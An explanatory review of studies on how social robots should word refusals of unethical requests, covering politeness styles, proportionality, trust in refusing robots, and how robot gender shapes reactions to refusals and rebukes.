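In 2024, Terran Mott and colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines tested proportionality on 31 students and proposed a refinement called bounded proportionality. A robot should still match its reply to the severity of the request, but it should use only direct wording, without hints or chumminess. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, a 2026 paper by Mott, Smith and colleagues, repeated the 2020 experiment online with 200 people. Tom Williams co-wrote both the replication and the original study.

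In the videos, a Furhat robot with a machine-like face helps two people, Sam and Riley, build a circuit. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: tamper with the codes for their pay, cheat on the task, bully Sam, or play a prank. The robot replies in one of four styles taken from politeness theory. Each participant watched four videos, which covered each request and each style once, and rated each reply on seven-point scales.

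| Style of reply | Harshness (7 = extremely harsh) | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and blunt ("bald on record") | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct, formal and respectful ("negative politeness") | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Indirect and familiar ("positive politeness") | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting ("off-record") | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants rated both direct styles as more effective and more appropriate than both indirect ones. The evidence was strong for all of these comparisons, with Bayes factors of 14 or more. But even the hinting replies scored above the middle of the scale for appropriateness, so people thought them less appropriate but still acceptable.

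Mott and colleagues also did not find the interaction they had predicted between severity and style, in which the best style would depend on the request. The Bayes factors for this interaction were 0.12 for effectiveness and 0.05 for proportionality, and a value below about a third counts as evidence against an effect. The value for appropriateness, 1.28, was inconclusive. The replication therefore did not reproduce the 2024 experiment's strong evidence of an interaction for both effectiveness and appropriateness.

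The lack of an interaction between request and reply is weaker evidence against proportionality than it may seem. Participants rated whether the reply was too polite or too harsh for the request, with 4 meaning a match. On such a scale, as in the harshness ratings of the 2019 Pepper study, the effects of request and reply can cancel out without interacting. Participants in the replication took severity into account, rating replies to the pay tampering as much too polite (2.83 on average) and replies to the prank as nearly right (3.88).

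The average was below 4 for every request and every style, so few replies can have seemed much too harsh. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a robot should avoid scolding people over small things, the part of proportionality that the 2019 study supported best. Mott and colleagues suggest that their four requests covered too narrow a range of severity.

They advise designers to use blunt wording for violations with material consequences and formal politeness for social ones. Their data provide stronger evidence for avoiding indirect wording than for switching between the two direct styles. Participants rated the formal style as more appropriate overall than the blunt one and about equally effective. A designer who wants a single default could reasonably choose the formal style, although participants also thought it the most over-polite of the four styles for what Riley had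 asked.

These results count against the mild reply in the 2020 experiment, which only hinted at disapproval by asking a question. One participant in the replication complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". The 2020 participants found the question about as harsh as it should be after the hint request, but a suitably gentle reply can still be unclear. A robot could instead say, "I'm sorry, but the rules don't allow me to give hints."

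In the 2020 experiment, the mild reply was indirect and the stern one was direct, so men's different reactions to the male and female robots' rebukes could have been reactions to directness or to the strength of the criticism. The replication shows that the two can be separated, because its participants rated the formal style, which was direct, as the most polite of all.

However, it did not vary the robot's gender. The robot always spoke with a voice called "Matthew", and one participant asked whether it was a man or a woman. The question of gender matters for bounded proportionality because research on people found a likeability penalty for women only when their dominance was explicit, and a robot that never hints has to be explicit. Formal politeness might spare a female-presenting robot this penalty, but testing this would require an experiment that compares male and female robots using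 the same direct wording.

Designers also have to decide what a refusal should include besides "no". In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave 54 people in Ukraine, most of them young, ten written scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something dangerous, such as lifting an overloaded crate. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative.

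This is good evidence that people can trust a robot that refuses a dangerous request. It does not show that expressing concern or offering an alternative makes a refusal more trustworthy, because the scenarios included no plain refusal for comparison. Offering an alternative also makes more sense when a crate is overloaded than when the robot is asked to look in someone's wallet, because in the second case the aim itself is wrong.

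### Choosing the robot's gender

In their review, Perugia and Lisy found little general support for the idea that giving a robot a male voice would make people accept its refusals more readily. Across 35 papers, robot gender had a main effect on only 22 of 132 outcome measures (17%). It had no main effect on any of the 15 measures of likeability, the 10 of competence or the 8 of acceptance. The effects that did appear mostly followed stereotypes. For instance, people tended to see female robots as warmer and as better suited to stereotypically female tasks.

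Interactions between robot gender and some other factor were more common, appearing on 32 measures (24%), including some from the 2020 study. An interaction can exist even when gender has no average effect. Suppose that a female voice makes a robot 0.3 points more likeable when it gives directions and 0.3 points less likeable when it rebukes someone. If a study gives both situations equal weight, the average difference between male and female robots will be zero, even though gender matters in each situation.

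Perugia and Lisy counted significant results rather than pooling effect sizes, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed in many small studies. But the papers averaged about 111 participants. If female robots everywhere faced a likeability penalty as large as the one for explicitly dominant women, roughly a third of studies that size should have detected it. None did, which is evidence against a general dislike of female robots. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because most of the robots in the review were explaining, conversing or helping with a task.

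Matching the robot's gender to the user's has no consistent advantage either. The robot's gender interacted with the participant's on 16 measures, and a match helped on eight and hurt on the other eight. In a short update covering 2021 and 2022, Perugia and Lisy found a preference for matching in service settings, but a robot serving a man and a woman together cannot match both.

More recent experiments on AI managers and partners show that gender labels can still affect how people treat machines, but not in a consistent direction. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) had 556 people in the United States solve a picture puzzle in teams of three. A manager, described as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender, then gave one member a bonus. The manager was fictitious, and the choice was random.

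Being passed over for a bonus resembles having a command refused, since both are unwelcome. Participants who missed out lowered their ratings of the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and the drop was steepest for female AI managers. Among men, the differences between kinds of manager were significant on all three measures. This is similar to men's reactions to the female robot's rebuke in 2020. But these comparisons are also imprecise, because there were only about 30 men who missed out for each kind of manager.

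Cui and Yasseri then helped run a larger test that did not reproduce the result. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,505 participants. In the first, 1,157 people read a short description of an AI manager that indicated its gender and competence. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, even among the roughly 780 people who received no bonus. Participants did rate a manager described as competent more favourably.

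In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a computer-generated face instead of a description. Participants, mainly those who had received the bonus, rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones. The differences were small, and because participants judged how feminine the face was only at the end, a good impression of the manager could have influenced that judgment. Even so, the result is evidence against a general penalty for female-presenting AI in positions of authority.

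Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, measured behaviour instead of opinions. They had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better together if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants cooperated with AI partners labelled female 55.0% of the time and with those labelled male 40.3% of the time.

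Participants cooperated more with female-labelled partners, but a larger share of their betrayals of these partners were exploitative, meaning that they expected the partner to cooperate and betrayed them anyway. Across human and AI partners, exploitation accounted for 48.6% of betrayals of female-labelled partners and 18.4% of betrayals of male-labelled partners, most of which reflected distrust. If people expect a female-presenting machine to be accommodating, its refusal may surprise them more, but the game cannot confirm this because it involved no refusals.

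None of these results gives designers a good reason to make refusing robots male, and even a reliable preference for male ones would not be reason enough. Perugia and Lisy argue that designers need not satisfy a preference for female service robots if it comes from discriminatory expectations about women, and the same argument applies to a preference for male robots that refuse.

### Having a female-presenting robot push back

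A designer could instead make a female-presenting robot respond firmly, even though stereotypes discourage this. Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022), tested this with 225 adults from universities in the United States (66), Sweden (82) and Japan (77). In their video, a female-presenting Furhat robot called Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says it would like to work with more girls. A young man insults it and says girls belong in the kitchen.

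Each participant saw Sara either decline to engage ("I won't respond to that"), give a reason ("That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots"), or insult the man in return. Participants then rated Sara's credibility on 11 questions covering qualities such as expertise and trustworthiness.

Winkle and colleagues found that participants rated Sara more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to engage, with a Bayes factor of 7.9. They also found evidence that this pattern did not vary with the participant's country or gender. The evidence comparing the reasoned reply with the insult was inconclusive, although they write in their discussion that the reasoned reply was more credible there too. The experiment therefore supports designing robots to answer with a reason, and gives no clear support for answering with an insult.

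Declining to engage was also direct, so directness alone does not explain why the reasoned reply did better. People may value a reason of any kind, or they may have agreed with this one. The experiment used only one example of each reply, so its results do not show which explanation is right.

Participants also chose how Sara should have responded from four other options, none of which was a reasoned rebuttal. In all three countries, the most popular choice was to show understanding of the man's frustration without apologizing. No woman in Sweden or the United States chose an apologetic reply, but about a quarter of the women in Japan did. Designers should therefore be cautious about using the same wording in every country, even though the credibility result held in all three.

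This study does not contradict the 2020 finding that men reacted differently to rebukes from male and female robots. Sara answered abuse directed at itself and at women, whereas Alice refused a request. A person can also find a robot credible without liking it. Most importantly, Winkle and colleagues compared replies from one female-presenting robot, with no male robot, while the 2020 study compared robots of different genders. A female-presenting robot could gain credibility by answering back and still gain less than a male one would.

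Winkle and colleagues, who include Jackson and Williams, write that participants in the 2020 experiment found it more acceptable for male robots to reject commands than for female-presenting ones. This overstates the result, because the evidence came mainly from men's reactions to rebukes.

Perugia and Lisy take the 2020 result as a reason to think harder about what female robots teach people. They prefer a firm reply to the joking, servile ones of early voice assistants, and recommend using gendered robots to challenge conventional gender roles. For a designer, this may mean accepting that some men will like the robot less, which is easier to justify when the robot is responding to abuse than when it is scolding someone over a board game.

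### Reducing the gender cues

Winkle and colleagues doubt that designers can avoid these choices by removing gender from the robot. They point out that people readily assign a gender to robots with few gender cues, and that an ambiguous humanoid may seem uncanny. They conclude that people will keep seeing robots as male or female, and that designers should present gender in ways that do not reinforce harmful stereotypes.

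Perugia and Lisy also accept that people spontaneously gender robots, even robot vacuum cleaners. But they found that gender cues encouraged stereotyping without making robots more likeable or acceptable. They therefore advise designers to use as few cues as possible, keep them subtle, and test how people see a robot's body before adding any. Where a task has strong gender associations, they suggest considering a less humanlike robot. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how designers should handle gender cues.

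The experiments on AI managers give some support to using fewer gender cues. Gender had no detectable effect when participants only read about the manager, but it did when they saw a face. The comparison is imperfect because one experiment defined gender by the manager's description and the other by each participant's perception. Neutrality is also hard to achieve, since some participants saw the faces intended to be neutral as male and others saw them as female.

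Even if designers remove gendered cues, people may still see the robot's body as male. Dennler and colleagues also found that designers cannot predict the combined effect of voice, clothing and task by adding up their separate effects. Designers could drop the gendered names and subtitle colours used in 2020 without making the robot less useful, but a robot that refuses aloud still needs a voice. They would have to test the whole robot as it refuses a command, since a stern refusal might itself make it seem more masculine.

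### Speaking differently to men and women

The 2020 results could also suggest that robots should be sterner with men. When the robot refused a man, participants thought it too polite, and men liked it more. A robot following this rule would rebuke a man for asking it to look in a wallet but speak more gently to a woman who asked the same.

That would be unfair to both. The man would be reproached more harshly for the same conduct, and the woman would be treated as less responsible for hers or less able to take criticism. The robot would also have to guess each person's gender from their face or voice, and would sometimes be wrong. The 2020 study's analysis included no nonbinary people, so it offers no guidance on how to address them.

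The evidence is too weak to outweigh these objections. The victim's gender always changed along with the requester's, and the statistical support was fragile. Approval from onlookers also does not show that a sterner tone towards men would be fair or would make them behave better.

A person's conduct is a better basis for varying the tone. One participant in the 2026 replication suggested that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had made improper requests before, and a politer one if this was the first time. This rule treats men and women alike while letting the robot become firmer. But the robot would have to remember who asked for what, and about 20 of the 200 participants raised concerns about the data it might collect or pass on. Some wanted to know whether it would report bad behaviour to others, such as supervisors. If it would, even a gently worded refusal could have serious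 consequences for the person who made the request.
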